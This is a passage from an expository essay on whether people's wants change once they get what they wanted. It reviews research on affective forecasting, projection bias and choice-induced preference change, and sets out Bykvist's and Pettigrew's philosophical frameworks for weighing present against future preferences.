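Agents like this might ignore things they know to be good, so Gershman also describes a mixed version in which part of the pull comes from *V* itself. With a weight of 0.3 on value and 0.7 on surprise, the pull in the example starts at 10 − 0.7 × 4 = 7.2 and falls to 10 − 0.7 × 10 = 3. A goal then keeps some of its attraction after the agent reaches it, much as van Praag's richer households keep some of the benefit of their income.

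Gershman cites a gambling experiment as evidence that people work this way. Participants' moment-to-moment happiness depended strongly on whether recent results were better or worse than expected. People also tend to prefer payments that rise over time, even when the total is smaller. This evidence doesn't test the claim that people choose careers or marriages for the surprise they expect from them.

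The agent in this model learns how to reach the goal and what to expect there. It doesn't find out that the goal was worth less than it had thought. In the example, the goal was worth 10 all along, more than the agent expected. If the agent had known this from the start, *V̂* would have equalled *V*, and in the version without the extra weight on value, the goal would never have attracted it.

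## Can people tell in advance what they will want?

People choose jobs, houses and partners partly by predicting how they will feel once they have them. In *Affective Forecasting*, Wilson and Gilbert (2003) divide these predictions into whether the feeling will be good or bad, which emotion it will be, how strong it will be and how long it will last. People are very good at predicting whether an event will make them feel good or bad, according to the Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting*. They are worse at predicting strength and duration, and usually overestimate both, an error psychologists call the *impact bias*.

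### Life after tenure

The best-known evidence comes from *Immune Neglect* (Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues, 1998). One of its six studies concerned tenure, the permanent post that American universities grant or refuse an assistant professor after some years. At the University of Texas, 33 assistant professors predicted how happy they would be, on a scale from 1 to 7, at various times after getting tenure or failing to get it. The researchers compared these predictions with the happiness of 47 people who had got tenure and 20 who had not.

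| | Got tenure: predicted | Got tenure: reported | No tenure: predicted | No tenure: reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years 1 to 5 | 5.90 | 5.24 | 3.42 | 4.71 |
| Years 6 to 10 | 5.65 | 5.82 | 4.97 | 5.23 |

The assistant professors thought tenure would make a difference of about two and a half points in the first five years. People who had been granted tenure and people who had been denied it differed by only half a point, which could be due to chance. The assistant professors did expect most of the difference to disappear after five years, and their predictions for years six to ten were about right, but they didn't expect to adapt so soon.

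Only seven people in the study had been denied tenure within the past five years, so the study could easily have missed a real difference in happiness. It also compared one group's predictions with a different group's reports of how they felt. Gilbert and colleagues point out that the people who most dreaded being denied tenure may have worked hardest to get it, so those who were denied may never have cared much.

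To get round this, the researchers also followed the same people through an election. In 1994 they questioned 57 voters leaving a polling station in Texas, and reached 25 of them a month after George Bush had beaten Ann Richards to become governor. Richards's supporters had predicted that their happiness would be 4.07 if Bush won, but they reported 5.33. They also thought better of Bush than they had predicted, although he had not yet taken office.

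Predictions about good events were much more accurate. Single students expected their happiness to be 5.79 six months into a relationship, and students who were in one reported between 5.7 and 5.9. Across the first three studies, the bias was fairly large for bad events (a correlation of about 0.4) and close to zero for good ones (between 0.02 and 0.12). On this evidence, people who get what they wanted are not badly disappointed, but people who don't get it feel better than they expected. An assistant professor who overestimates how unhappy they would be without tenure may still give up too much to get it.

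### Why people expect too much

One cause is *focalism*, thinking about a single event and forgetting everything else that will be going on. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) explain that football fans who imagine their team winning a big game think about the game, and not about deadlines at work or the car that needs fixing. When researchers asked fans to consider how they would spend the days after a game, the fans' predictions became more moderate but were still too extreme.

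The other cause is *immune neglect*. After a setback, people find reasons to feel better, for example by deciding that the committee was biased or the fiancé was never right for them. Gilbert and colleagues call this the psychological immune system, and argue that people overlook it when predicting their feelings because it works mostly unnoticed. In one experiment, some students received an unflattering verdict on their personality from either a computer program or a team of expert clinicians. Others only predicted their reactions, and expected to feel equally bad either way, even though a computer's verdict is easier to dismiss.

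Immune neglect can explain only why people overestimate the effects of bad events, because people don't need to recover from good ones. When a success makes people less happy than they expected, focalism is the more likely explanation.

In their 2000 chapter "Miswanting", Gilbert and Wilson use the word to mean wanting something that you won't like when you get it. The nurse who hated budgets had miswanted her promotion. Bykvist's single person is different, because they could enjoy being married and still come to prefer being single.

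### How much of the bias comes from the question?

In most of these studies, researchers ask people to imagine an event and predict how happy they will be "in general" some time afterwards. Later the researchers ask how happy they are in general, without mentioning the event. In *Accuracy and Artifact* (2012), Levine, Lench and colleagues suspected that people misunderstood the first question. Someone who has just imagined losing an election may think the researcher wants to know how they will feel about losing it.

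Levine and colleagues tested this on 394 students before the 2008 American presidential election. Half predicted how happy they would be in general if Barack Obama won, and half predicted how happy they would be *about* his winning. The two groups gave almost identical answers, averaging 7.43 and 7.50 out of 9 among Obama's supporters, and 3.01 and 3.06 among John McCain's. After Obama won, students who reported their happiness in general had overestimated how much the result would affect it, as people usually do. But McCain's supporters felt as bad about the result as they had predicted, and Obama's supporters felt slightly better about it than predicted.

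In a separate group of students, at least three quarters of those who answered the general question said they had taken it to be about how they would feel when thinking of the election. To try to prevent this misunderstanding in a study of exam grades, the researchers asked some students, before the general question, how they would feel about their grade and whether it would affect their overall mood. Among students whose grade was lower than they expected, asking these questions first reduced the error from 1.94 to 0.63 points on a nine-point scale.

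Levine and colleagues also combined 84 earlier studies. People overestimated their feelings by a large amount, 0.80 standard deviations, when they reported how they felt in general after a delay. The overestimate was 0.37 standard deviations when they reported how they felt about the event itself after a delay, and about zero when they reported this immediately.

Wilson and Gilbert (2013), in *The impact bias is alive and well*, replied that this analysis left out studies that contradicted it, misclassified others, and mixed in experiments designed to reduce the bias. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013) reported in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* that Wilson and Gilbert's corrections raised the figure of 0.37 to 0.53, and the figure near zero to 0.50, or 0.35 without the most disputed studies. They rejected most of the recoding and pointed out that each of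 these figures came from only about seven studies.

They then repeated one of the 1998 experiments, in which people predicted how bad they would feel after reading about a child's death. The average prediction was 4.92 on a nine-point scale. People who had just read the article reported an average of 4.33, which was not significantly different from the prediction. Reports averaged 3.41 after a few questions about how well the article was written, and 2.93 after a two-minute video. People overestimated how bad they would feel, as in the original experiment, but only when something had distracted them from the article.

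Both sides accept that people overestimate how much an event will affect their happiness in general. Part of the measured error comes from how the question is worded, but in the exam study a significant error remained when the question was clear. Too few studies have measured how people feel about the event itself to know whether they overestimate that too.

But the misunderstanding may be a problem for someone making a decision. A nurse wondering how happy a promotion would make her may imagine how she will feel when she thinks about being ward manager, but she will spend most of her time thinking about other things.

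### Predictions that don't mention the event

A German survey avoids the problem with the wording because its questions don't mention any event. Every year it asks people how satisfied they are with their lives, from 0 to 10, and between 1991 and 2004 it also asked how they thought they would feel in five years. *(Mis-)Predicted Subjective Well-Being Following Life Events* (Odermatt and Stutzer, 2019) compares the predictions people made in their first interview after a major event with their satisfaction five to six years after the event. The table gives changes from each person's satisfaction level in the years well before the event.

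| Event | Change in the first year | Predicted change in five years | Actual change after 5 to 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death of a partner | −1.24 | −0.62 | +0.02 |
| Unemployment | −0.82 | −0.38 | −0.16 |
| Disability | −0.65 | −0.49 | −0.29 |
| Marriage | +0.35 | +0.20 | +0.07 |
| Separation | −0.60 | +0.05 | 0.00 |

People who had lost a partner expected to recover only halfway in five years, but on average they recovered completely. Newly unemployed and newly disabled people were also too pessimistic, and newly married people were too optimistic. People who had separated were about right.

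The marriage result is the most relevant to getting what you want, but it is one of the weakest. It was marginally significant, and it shrank by about two thirds when the researchers included only people who gave both a prediction and a later rating.

People probably underestimate their recovery at least partly because they don't foresee how much they will adapt to their new circumstances. Failing to expect a new partner or job is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Odermatt and Stutzer found errors of similar size among people who were still widowed or disabled five years later. Some of the error may also arise because people who have just rated their present lives stay close to that number when they rate the future.

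### Judging the future by present tastes

Economists have a simple formula for this kind of mistake. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, argue that people exaggerate how closely their future tastes will resemble their present ones. They treat a prediction as a weighted mix of the two:

predicted utility = (1 − *b*) × utility with future tastes + *b* × utility with present tastes

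Utility here means how much a person values something. If *b* is 0, the prediction is correct. If *b* is 1, the person assumes that their tastes won't change at all.

Suppose someone in a noisy flat is thinking of buying a house in the country. With their present tastes they would value its quietness at 9, but once they are used to the quiet they will value it at 5. If *b* is 0.5, they predict 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 9 = 7. They foresee that the pleasure will fade, but underestimate how much. If they could instead spend the money on something they would value at 6, they will still buy the house and be worse off. Loewenstein and colleagues show that projection bias can lead to misguided purchases like this one. It can also make people who get used to a standard of living spend more, and save less, than they planned.

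Odermatt and Stutzer used a version of the formula to estimate *b* from the survey. Widowed people's predictions were too low by 0.63 points, and their satisfaction rose by 1.26 points from the first year, so *b* was 0.63 ÷ 1.26, or about 0.5. It was about 0.3 for unemployment and between 0.45 and 0.6 for marriage and disability. Their *b* also includes mistakes about future circumstances, so these figures don't measure misjudged tastes alone.

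### Values that change without warning

People may make the same mistake about what they care about. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The end of history illusion*, asked more than 19,000 people how much their personality, values and tastes had changed in the past ten years, or would change in the next ten. At every age, people expected to change less than people ten years older said they had changed. People also offered about $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years, but only about $80 to see their favourite band from ten years ago perform now.

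These comparisons don't prove that people underestimate how much they will change, because the older group may have exaggerated how different they used to be. For personality, exaggeration doesn't seem to be the main explanation. A survey that tested the same Americans about ten years apart found changes of roughly the size people remembered.

A more basic objection is that people may expect to change without knowing in which direction. If someone is certain to become either two points more outgoing or two points less, and both are equally likely, their best guess is no change. People also do expect change in some things. Odermatt and Stutzer cite research showing that young Germans overestimate how satisfied they will be with their lives in five years, while older people underestimate it.

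*The Mommy Effect* (Ilyana Kuziemko and colleagues, 2018) found that women in Britain and the United States were much less likely to have a job after their first child, and that many had not expected this. After becoming mothers, women were more likely to say that family life suffers when women work. On average, they said parenthood was harder than they had expected. Both effects were stronger among more educated women.

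Kuziemko and colleagues think these women had learned how hard it is to combine work and children. Some may instead have come to care more about being at home, or have adopted views that justified a choice they had made. A survey of attitudes can't easily distinguish these explanations, and parts of parenthood may be impossible to imagine beforehand. Earlier generations of American girls finishing school underestimated how likely they were to be working in their thirties, while those finishing in recent decades overestimated it.

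### Illness seen from outside and inside

People who are ill or disabled usually rate life with their condition higher than the general public does. This matters because health services use such ratings to decide which treatments are worth paying for. To get these ratings, researchers often ask people how many years of life they would give up to spend the rest in full health.

Healthy people may be making the mistakes already described, by thinking only about the illness and underestimating how well they would adapt. They may also be picturing a worse case than most patients have. Patients may use the scale differently, for example by comparing themselves with other patients. Or they may have come to value different things, like the tennis player who took up Scrabble.

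The German survey supports the idea that people underestimate adaptation, since newly disabled people were too pessimistic even though they knew what their condition was like. But they had not fully recovered after five years, so disability still made a difference.

Patients also make the opposite mistake, expecting too much from something they badly want. Dylan Smith and colleagues (2008) asked people with kidney failure how good their lives would be after a transplant. Those who got one were better off, but by less than they had predicted. Levine and colleagues put the overestimate at 0.84 standard deviations, whereas the errors about good events in the 1998 studies were small. The patients also remembered their lives before the transplant as worse than they had said at the time.

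In an earlier study, Smith and colleagues (2006) compared people living with a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen for waste, with people whose colostomy had been reversed. Those who had had the reversal rated life with a colostomy lower than current patients did, and about as low as people who had never had one.

### Which mistakes information could correct

Another ward manager could easily have corrected the nurse's mistake by telling her about the budgets. Widowed people could learn from the German figures that others in their position recovered faster than they had expected, although an average doesn't show how any one person will fare. Focalism is harder to correct, since even football fans who thought through the rest of their week still overestimated how much the game would affect their happiness.

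The former colostomy patients are the hardest to help because they had already lived with the condition. If they had forgotten how well they coped, showing them their earlier answers could remind them. But if they remembered accurately and now cared more about what a colostomy had prevented them from doing, they were not mistaken about the facts, and more information would not make their ratings match those of current patients.

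## Does choosing something make people want it more?

Experiments on small choices suggest that choosing something makes people like it a little more, as may have happened when the nurse picked the ward over the research post. But psychologists overestimated this effect for fifty years, because their standard experiment would have shown it even if nobody's preferences had changed.

### Rate, choose, rate again

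Brehm described that 1956 experiment in *Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives*. He asked women studying psychology at the University of Minnesota to rate eight household articles, including a toaster, a desk lamp and a portable radio, on a scale from 1 to 8. He told each student that she would get one of them as payment, and let her choose between two. He said he had picked the two at random, but he had used her ratings to pick them. Some students chose between articles they had rated at most a point and a half apart, and others between articles they had rated two or three points apart. Once a student had chosen, Brehm put the article in its box, tied it with string and left it with her belongings. She then read reports on four of the articles and rated all eight again.

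Some students chose between two items they had rated nearly equally, and read reports only about other items. On average, their rating of the chosen item rose by 0.26 points and their rating of the rejected one fell by 0.66, after a correction for the tendency of extreme ratings to drift back towards the middle. Owning the item doesn't seem to explain the rise, because 30 students who were given an item without choosing it did not like it any better afterwards.

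Brehm was testing the theory of *cognitive dissonance*, developed by his adviser, Leon Festinger. According to this theory, people feel uncomfortable when what they think conflicts with what they have done. If a student takes the toaster, every good thing about the radio counts against her decision. She can ease the discomfort by thinking better of the toaster and worse of the radio. The discomfort should be greatest when she liked the two almost equally before choosing. Ratings did move further apart after these close choices, although in one of Brehm's two comparisons the difference could have been due to chance.

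### Why the ratings would move apart anyway

In *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), Chen and Risen proved that this kind of experiment will find the same pattern even if everyone's preferences stay fixed. They assumed only that ratings imperfectly measure what people like and that people tend to choose what they like.

Suppose a group of people rate two posters, A and B, and each rating is randomly either one point too high or one point too low. They all rate both posters 7, so each person's true rating of each poster must be either 6 or 8. Suppose the four combinations of true ratings are equally common. Each person chooses the poster they really like more, or tosses a coin if they like both equally. Then they rate the posters again, with new random errors that cancel out on average.

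| Real liking for A and B | Poster chosen | Average second rating of chosen poster | Average second rating of rejected poster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 6 | Either | 6 | 6 |
| 6 and 8 | B | 8 | 6 |
| 8 and 6 | A | 8 | 6 |
| 8 and 8 | Either | 8 | 8 |
| Average | | 7.5 | 6.5 |

The chosen poster's rating rises from 7 to 7.5 and the rejected poster's rating falls from 7 to 6.5, although nobody has changed their mind about either. This happens because people tend to choose the poster they underrated the first time.

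Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated the experiment 10,000 times with fixed preferences. Ratings moved apart after choices between equally rated items but hardly at all after easy choices, which is also the pattern dissonance theory predicts. *Choice-induced preference change under a sequential sampling model framework* reports that researchers still find the effect strongest when choices are difficult, but that pattern alone can't show that dissonance is responsible.

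Brehm's comparison with the gift group has a related problem. He left out 48 students who chose the article they had rated lower, but he couldn't leave out the students in the gift group who would have done the same, because that group never had to choose. He reported that the omission did not explain his results, since the 48 students' ratings had, if anything, also moved in favour of what they chose. But by Chen and Risen's argument, those ratings would have moved that way even if the students' preferences hadn't changed.

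The same mistake can affect studies that use no second rating. Chen and Risen discuss an experiment in which four-year-olds who had rated three stickers equally chose between two of them, and then between the rejected sticker and the third one. They picked the rejected sticker only 37% of the time. The researchers had assumed this would be 50% if choosing had no effect. But suppose a child has slight preferences among stickers A, B and C, and picks A over B. Only three orders fit that choice: ABC, ACB and CAB. C comes ahead of B in two of them, so a child whose preferences stayed fixed should pick B only about a third of the time, which is close to the observed 37%.

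### Experiments that avoid the problem

Chen and Risen addressed this by having a control group make the same choice too late for it to affect the rankings. They asked 80 students to rank 15 art prints twice and to choose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth. Half chose before the second ranking, and half chose after it. The two prints moved apart by 2.20 places among students who chose before the second ranking and by 1.75 places among those who chose after it, a difference that could easily have been chance. In a second experiment, 100 students knew they would get the print they chose. The prints moved apart by 1.94 places in one group and 0.94 in the other, a difference just short of statistical significance.

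Other researchers have people choose blindly. In *Do Decisions Shape Preference?* (2010), participants thought they were choosing between two holiday destinations that flashed on a screen too briefly to see. The screen really showed strings of nonsense letters, so their choices could not reflect what they liked. Afterwards they gave higher ratings to the destinations they believed they had chosen, but not to those a computer had chosen for them.

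Izuma and Murayama combined four early studies that dealt with the problem properly and found an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.61 in a meta-analysis of uncorrected studies. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) combined 43 corrected studies with 2,191 participants in total. It found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49) and no sign that journals had published only positive results. By the usual convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. Choosing does seem to change preferences, but perhaps a third of the effect in the older research came from the way researchers measured it.

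### Choices that teach people nothing

*Does choice change preferences?* (Alós-Ferrer and Granic, 2021) tested the *mere choice effect*, the idea that choosing something makes people want it more even when the choice tells them nothing. The experiment found no effect. The researchers planned their analysis in advance and paid each participant according to one of their choices, picked at random.

One lottery in the experiment gave a 32% chance of £4.70 and otherwise paid £1.50. Participants first saw it beside either an obviously worse lottery, such as one with the same prizes but only a 27% chance of the larger one, or an obviously better lottery. Nearly everyone took the better lottery in each pair, so the researchers could decide at random who would choose the £4.70 lottery and who would reject it. Participants then chose between the £4.70 lottery and a new, safer one that gave a 38% chance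 of £3.70 and otherwise paid £1.70.

Each person made eight choices of this second kind. Those who had earlier chosen the original lotteries picked them 6.05 times on average, compared with 6.02 times for those who had rejected them. The researchers excluded anyone who had ever taken an obviously worse lottery, which left 586 people in the comparison. A sample that size would have about a three in four chance of detecting an effect half as large as Enisman and colleagues' average.

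The result may differ from the meta-analysis because people who take an obviously better lottery give up nothing, so they have no discomfort to ease and no reason to conclude anything about their own tastes. Participants in the holiday experiment gave up nothing they could see either, but they believed they had made a real choice. They also knew only the names of the destinations and had to judge for themselves how appealing each one was, whereas the lotteries came with exact prizes and odds. Finally, a slight increase in liking may raise a rating without changing what someone picks when money is at stake. Alós-Ferrer and Granic did not test choices that involve a real trade-off, the kind that Brehm studied and the nurse faced.

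### Choices people never made

People can also come to prefer something because they wrongly believe they chose it. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013), 40 participants looked at pairs of photographs of women and pointed to the face they found more attractive. For some pairs, the experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked them to explain their choice. For three of these pairs, she used a card trick to hand them the rejected photograph instead. Participants noticed no more than a third of the swaps. The rest of the time, they explained a choice they had not made. Psychologists call this failure to notice the swap *choice blindness*.

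Later the participants chose from the same pairs again, without any tricks. They picked the face they had originally chosen 93% of the time when there had been no swap, but 57% of the time after a swap. When they hadn't noticed the swap, they picked it 44% of the time, so they more often picked the face they had originally rejected. At the end, they also rated the rejected faces higher when they saw each face on its own.

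Spending more time looking at the swapped face doesn't explain this. In a second experiment, some participants held the photo they had rejected for ten seconds, knowing they had rejected it. They kept to their original choice 78% of the time, compared with 62% for participants whose photos the experimenter had secretly swapped. Believing they had chosen the face seems to have mattered for the second group, although giving reasons for the supposed choice may also have helped persuade them.

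Johansson and colleagues think people inferred what they liked from what they appeared to have done, an explanation called *self-perception*. *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time* similarly suggests that people may learn their own preferences much as they learn other people's, by observing behavior. In another experiment, participants' pupils widened when they noticed a swap but not when they missed one, which suggests that the missed swaps caused no discomfort. This is some evidence against dissonance as the explanation here, but dissonance and self-perception are hard to tell apart because they make nearly the same predictions.

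### Changing preferences while deciding

Both theories say that people adjust their preferences to fit a choice they have made, or think they have made. But some of the change may happen before they choose. In *Transient Value Refinements During Deliberation Facilitate Choice*, Lee and Holyoak (2023) had 178 people rate snack foods on a 100-point scale, choose between pairs of them, and rate them all again. Two of the three groups also rated both snacks while they were deciding.

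Before people chose between the two snacks, the gap in their ratings widened in favour of the one they were about to choose, by 4.0 points in one group and 6.5 in the other. In the final ratings, the gap was only about 2 points wider than at the start. When the gap widened more during the decision, people chose faster and felt more confident.

Lee and Holyoak suggest that people start with a rough idea of how much they like each snack and refine it when they have to choose. They may exaggerate the difference between the snacks while deciding, which makes the decision easier, and keep part of the change afterwards. Alternatively, people may have silently made up their minds first and then moved the sliders to match. The researchers used simulations to check that random error could not explain all of their results, but it may still explain some.

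Whether the later preference is the better guide depends partly on which explanation is right. If choosing made the nurse think harder about both jobs, her new view may be better informed than her old one. If she now thinks less of the research post because she is uncomfortable about having turned it down, she has learned nothing about it. The people who came to prefer the swapped faces relied on a false belief about what they had chosen.

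### Asking people to choose is an intervention

Many economists infer what people want from what they choose. This works well if choosing doesn't change people's preferences, but the corrected experiments suggest that it sometimes changes them a little.

Suppose an adviser asks a client who likes three flats about equally to choose between flats A and B, and the client picks A. The client probably liked A slightly more already. But rejecting B may also have made the client like it less, which would make them a little more likely to pick C if the next choice is between B and C. If the adviser had started with B and C, the final ranking might have been different. The adviser can't tell from the answers alone how much of the ranking existed before the questions, and an AI system that learns from choices it has influenced has the same problem. The adviser could vary the order of the questions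 between clients to see how much it matters on average, but couldn't test both orders on the same client, because the first round of questions may already have changed the client's preferences.

For most choices, the shift is probably too small to change which option people prefer. In one of Lee and Holyoak's groups, the snacks in a typical pair started about 25 points apart, so a 2-point change in the gap would rarely reverse anyone's ranking. The order of the questions matters mainly when people start with only a slight preference.

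Nobody knows how long these changes last. *When Flexibility Is Stable* describes one study in which book ratings stayed changed for half an hour after a choice, and another in which job ratings changed after 15 minutes but were back to normal after 90. Both used the uncorrected design. PsyPost's *Our preferences change to reflect the choices we make* describes a study in which 39 students' ratings of holiday destinations were still changed three years later. Izuma and Murayama doubt this result because the students made the control choices three years after the others, when their choices may have been more or less consistent. The study also did not report a significant difference from the control choices after three years.

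Most of this research used posters, snacks, photographs and imagined holidays. People have much more to justify when they choose a career, which could make the effect stronger. But the nurse will also spend years learning what running a ward is like, and that experience could outweigh any extra liking that came from choosing the job.

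## If wants depend on the outcome, whose preferences decide which outcome is better?

Choosing between posters or between snacks shifts people's preferences only slightly, but a career or a marriage can change them enough to reverse how they rank their options. An adviser who wants to give someone the life that is better by that person's own preferences then has to choose between the preferences the person has now, the ones they would have afterwards, and a mixture of the two.

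This is a problem even for people who think some lives are better than others regardless of what anyone prefers. If married life and single life are equally worthwhile for someone, only their preferences can decide between the two, and those preferences depend on whether they marry.

### A grid of possible attitudes

Bykvist sets the problem out in a grid. Each row gives the attitudes a person would have if they led a particular life, and each column is a life they could have an attitude towards. A positive number means they would favour that life, a negative number means they would disfavour it, and zero means they would be neutral. The choice between teaching in Oxford and playing the fiddle in Sweden might look like this:

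| | Attitude to Oxford life | Attitude to fiddler's life |
|---|---|---|
| If they become a philosopher in Oxford | 0 | −2 |
| If they become a fiddler in Sweden | 6 | 8 |

A person who could become a philosopher in Oxford or a fiddler would prefer whichever life they chose. As a philosopher, they would be neutral about life in Oxford and dislike the idea of life as a fiddler. As a fiddler, they would favour both lives, but fiddling more.

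The person who would prefer to be married if single, and single if married, might have these attitudes:

| | Attitude to single life | Attitude to married life |
|---|---|---|
| If they stay single | −2 | 0 |
| If they marry | 8 | 6 |

Whichever life they led, they would no longer rank it first. The numbers represent attitudes to whole lives, and Bykvist assumes these attitudes stay the same throughout each life. He counts only rational and autonomous preferences, so nobody can solve the problem by dismissing one set as confused.

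### Two rules that contradict each other

If a person's attitudes determine what is good for them, two rules seem hard to deny. By the *own-life rule*, a life is good for someone if and only if they would favour it while living it. By the *agreement rule*, if someone would prefer one life to another whichever of the two they led, then that life is better for them. Bykvist, who calls these rules World-Bound Well-Being and Dominance, shows that they can contradict each other. His example is abstract, but the numbers could describe someone deciding whether to emigrate:

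| | Attitude to staying | Attitude to emigrating |
|---|---|---|
| If they stay | 0 | −2 |
| If they emigrate | 8 | 6 |

If they stay, they are neutral about their life and dislike the thought of having left. If they emigrate, they are glad of their new life but think even more fondly of the one they would have had at home. The contradiction follows in four steps:

1. Staying is not good for them, because they would not favour that life while living it (0).
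2. Emigrating is good for them, because they would favour that life while living it (6).
3. A life that isn't good for someone can't be better for them than a life that is, so staying is not better.
4. They would prefer staying whichever life they led (0 is more than −2, and 8 is more than 6), so by the agreement rule staying is better.

This person's ranking never changes. The rules conflict because emigrating would make them feel much better about both lives.

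Many economists would drop the own-life rule because they think only comparisons between options matter. They could add that the emigrant will regret leaving. Bykvist replies that the 6 already includes the regret, since it is the emigrant's attitude to their whole life, including any homesickness. He also gives a case without regret, in which someone would rate both of two lives at −20 if they led the first and at 20 if they led the second. They would be indifferent between the lives either way, so someone who looks only at comparisons has to call the lives equally good, even though this person would hate living the first and love living the second.

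The agreement rule can also produce a circle. Suppose someone could live in a city, in a village or on the coast, and would rank the three differently in each place:

| Where they live | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | Coast | City | Village |
| Village | City | Village | Coast |
| Coast | Village | Coast | City |

Suppose one place is better for a person than another if they would prefer it whichever of the two they lived in. By this rule, the city could be better for someone than the village, the village better than the coast, and the coast better than the city. Each comparison is consistent on its own, but an adviser who followed the rule could never find a best place for this person to live.

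In each comparison, the rule ignores what the person would think if they lived in the third place. Counting that view would break the circle, because there they would always disagree with the ranking. It would not help with emigration, where there are only two lives and the person would prefer staying whichever one they lived.

### Going by present preferences

The simplest answer is to use the preferences the person has when they choose. Strohmaier and Messerli discuss it using the example of Anne, who now prefers travelling to having a child but would probably prefer family life if she had one. The philosopher Yoaav Isaacs argues that a person should do what is best by their current beliefs and preferences, so Anne should keep travelling.

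One argument for this is that rational choice means finding good ways to reach the goals you have, and Anne doesn't yet have the goals of a mother. Present preferences can also take future ones into account. Someone who likes lemon sorbet on Mondays and dark chocolate ice cream on Fridays will order chocolate for Friday, because all week they want to enjoy what they eat. If they also counted Friday's taste separately, they would count it twice.

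This works less well when people's values change, not just their tastes. Strohmaier and Messerli imagine Luke, who values hard work and resents that he will one day want to retire and go fishing. He might save less money so that his older self can't afford to. If only present preferences count, Luke has no reason not to do this.

Bykvist considers a related proposal, judging each life by the preferences the person ends up with. The Oxford life would then be better for someone who moves to Oxford, and the fiddler's life for someone who moves to Sweden. But the proposal couldn't help them choose, because they would first have to know which life they were going to choose. An adviser could avoid this by always using the preferences the person had before choosing. But then whether a fiddler has a good life would depend on the preferences of someone who had never lived as one.

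Another way to avoid the contradiction is to say that a life can be better only relative to a particular set of attitudes. The Oxford life is better relative to the philosopher's attitudes, and the fiddler's life is better relative to the fiddler's. This view takes no side between them. But someone facing the choice wants to know which life would be better for them, and this view doesn't answer that question. Bykvist regards the view as a last resort.

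### Judging each life by the person who lives it

Bykvist himself keeps the own-life rule and gives up the agreement rule. To compare two lives, he asks how much the person would favour each one while living it. Those numbers are on the grid's diagonal, from top left to bottom right. By this test, emigrating is better than staying (6 against 0), the fiddler's life is better than the Oxford life (8 against 0), and marriage is better than single life (6 against −2), even though the married person would rather be single.

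Judging each life by how the person would feel about it while leading it gives the same answer whichever life they choose, and it ranks the life they would love above the life they would hate. Adding up the attitudes of all their possible selves, including those who would never lead the life in question, makes the two lives equal, because each gets −20 from one self and 20 from the other. Bykvist concludes that how you would have felt about a life if you had never led it doesn't affect how good that life is for you.

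The marriage grid also shows why someone might object. Marrying would raise this person's attitude to married life from 0 to 6, but it would raise their attitude to single life even more, from −2 to 8. Marriage ranks higher because it would make them more positive about both lives. A drug with the same effect might give them an equally good reason to choose a life, unless its effects failed Bykvist's test of autonomy.

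Richard Pettigrew, the philosopher who wrote the Open for Debate article on choosing to become a parent, raises a similar worry in a 2018 draft of his book *Choosing for Changing Selves*. He considers a rule that judges each moment of a life by what the person values at that moment. The rule implies that people should accept any change in their values, however drastic, if their new values would be better satisfied than their old ones. Pettigrew thinks that someone willing to do this can hardly be said to value anything.

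Pettigrew also describes Chinara, who badly wants to have written a novel but knows that she will stop caring about it once she finishes it. She gets no satisfaction from half-written novels, so she never has what she wants at the time she wants it. The rule counts against writing the book, but he thinks it would be perfectly rational for her to start. Bykvist's grid can't represent Chinara because it holds attitudes fixed throughout a life.

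Moreno objects to Bykvist's later use of the diagonal to compare periods within one life. Suppose a young woman loves her watch and hates that she will own a certain ring when she is old. On the diagonal view, only her attitudes to what she owns now affect how well off she is now, so her hatred of owning the ring later doesn't count. If she really minds, Moreno sees no reason to ignore it. Moreno suggests that the diagonal view seems right because people often don't mind. Someone who loves grapes now but will dislike them in old age usually doesn't care whether they will eat grapes then.

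This objection is weaker against Bykvist's comparison of whole lives. If the person marries, the self who would have stayed single never exists, and so can't be unhappy about the marriage.

### Averaging past, present and future selves

Pettigrew proposes treating a person as a group made up of their past, present and future selves. Whoever is choosing now makes the decision on behalf of the whole group and gives each self's values some weight:

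value of an outcome = *w*₁ × past utility + *w*₂ × present utility + *w*₃ × future utility

The weights add up to 1, and only selves who would exist if the outcome came about receive any weight. If the person is unsure what will happen, they combine these values with their current estimates of how likely each outcome is.

Pettigrew's main example is Aneri, who has to choose between training for the police and working as a conservation officer. At present she values conformity only slightly more than directing her own work, and the police would give her very little room to do that, so she gives police work a utility of 3 and conservation work 5. If she joined the police, she would come to value conformity more, and would then give police work 10. In conservation her values would stay the same. Suppose she ignores her past self and gives her present self a weight of *w*:

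police = 3*w* + 10(1 − *w*) = 10 − 7*w*

conservation = 5*w* + 5(1 − *w*) = 5

| Weight on Aneri's present self | Police | Conservation | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | Conservation |
| 0.8 | 4.4 | 5 | Conservation |
| 5/7 (about 0.71) | 5 | 5 | Equal |
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 5 | Police |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Police |

If Aneri gives her present preferences a weight of 1, she decides by them alone. If she gives them a weight of 0, she judges each career by how she would feel about it once she was in it, as on Bykvist's view. Pettigrew's approach lets her choose a weight in between.

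Strohmaier and Messerli's version for Anne includes her past self, who dreamed of having a family. They weight her past self at 0.1, her present self at 0.6 and her future self at 0.3, which gives family life a total of 1.4 and travelling 1.6. But if half of the future weight goes to a possible future Anne who would love family life and score it 5 instead of 2, its total rises to 1.85 and it becomes the better choice.

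#### Who sets the weights?

Pettigrew thinks rationality sets hardly any limits on the weights people give their past and future selves, though some weights are more reasonable than others. People should give some weight to future selves because the decision affects those selves. They may also owe something to past selves whose sacrifices they now benefit from. They can reasonably give more weight to selves who share more of their memories, beliefs and values.

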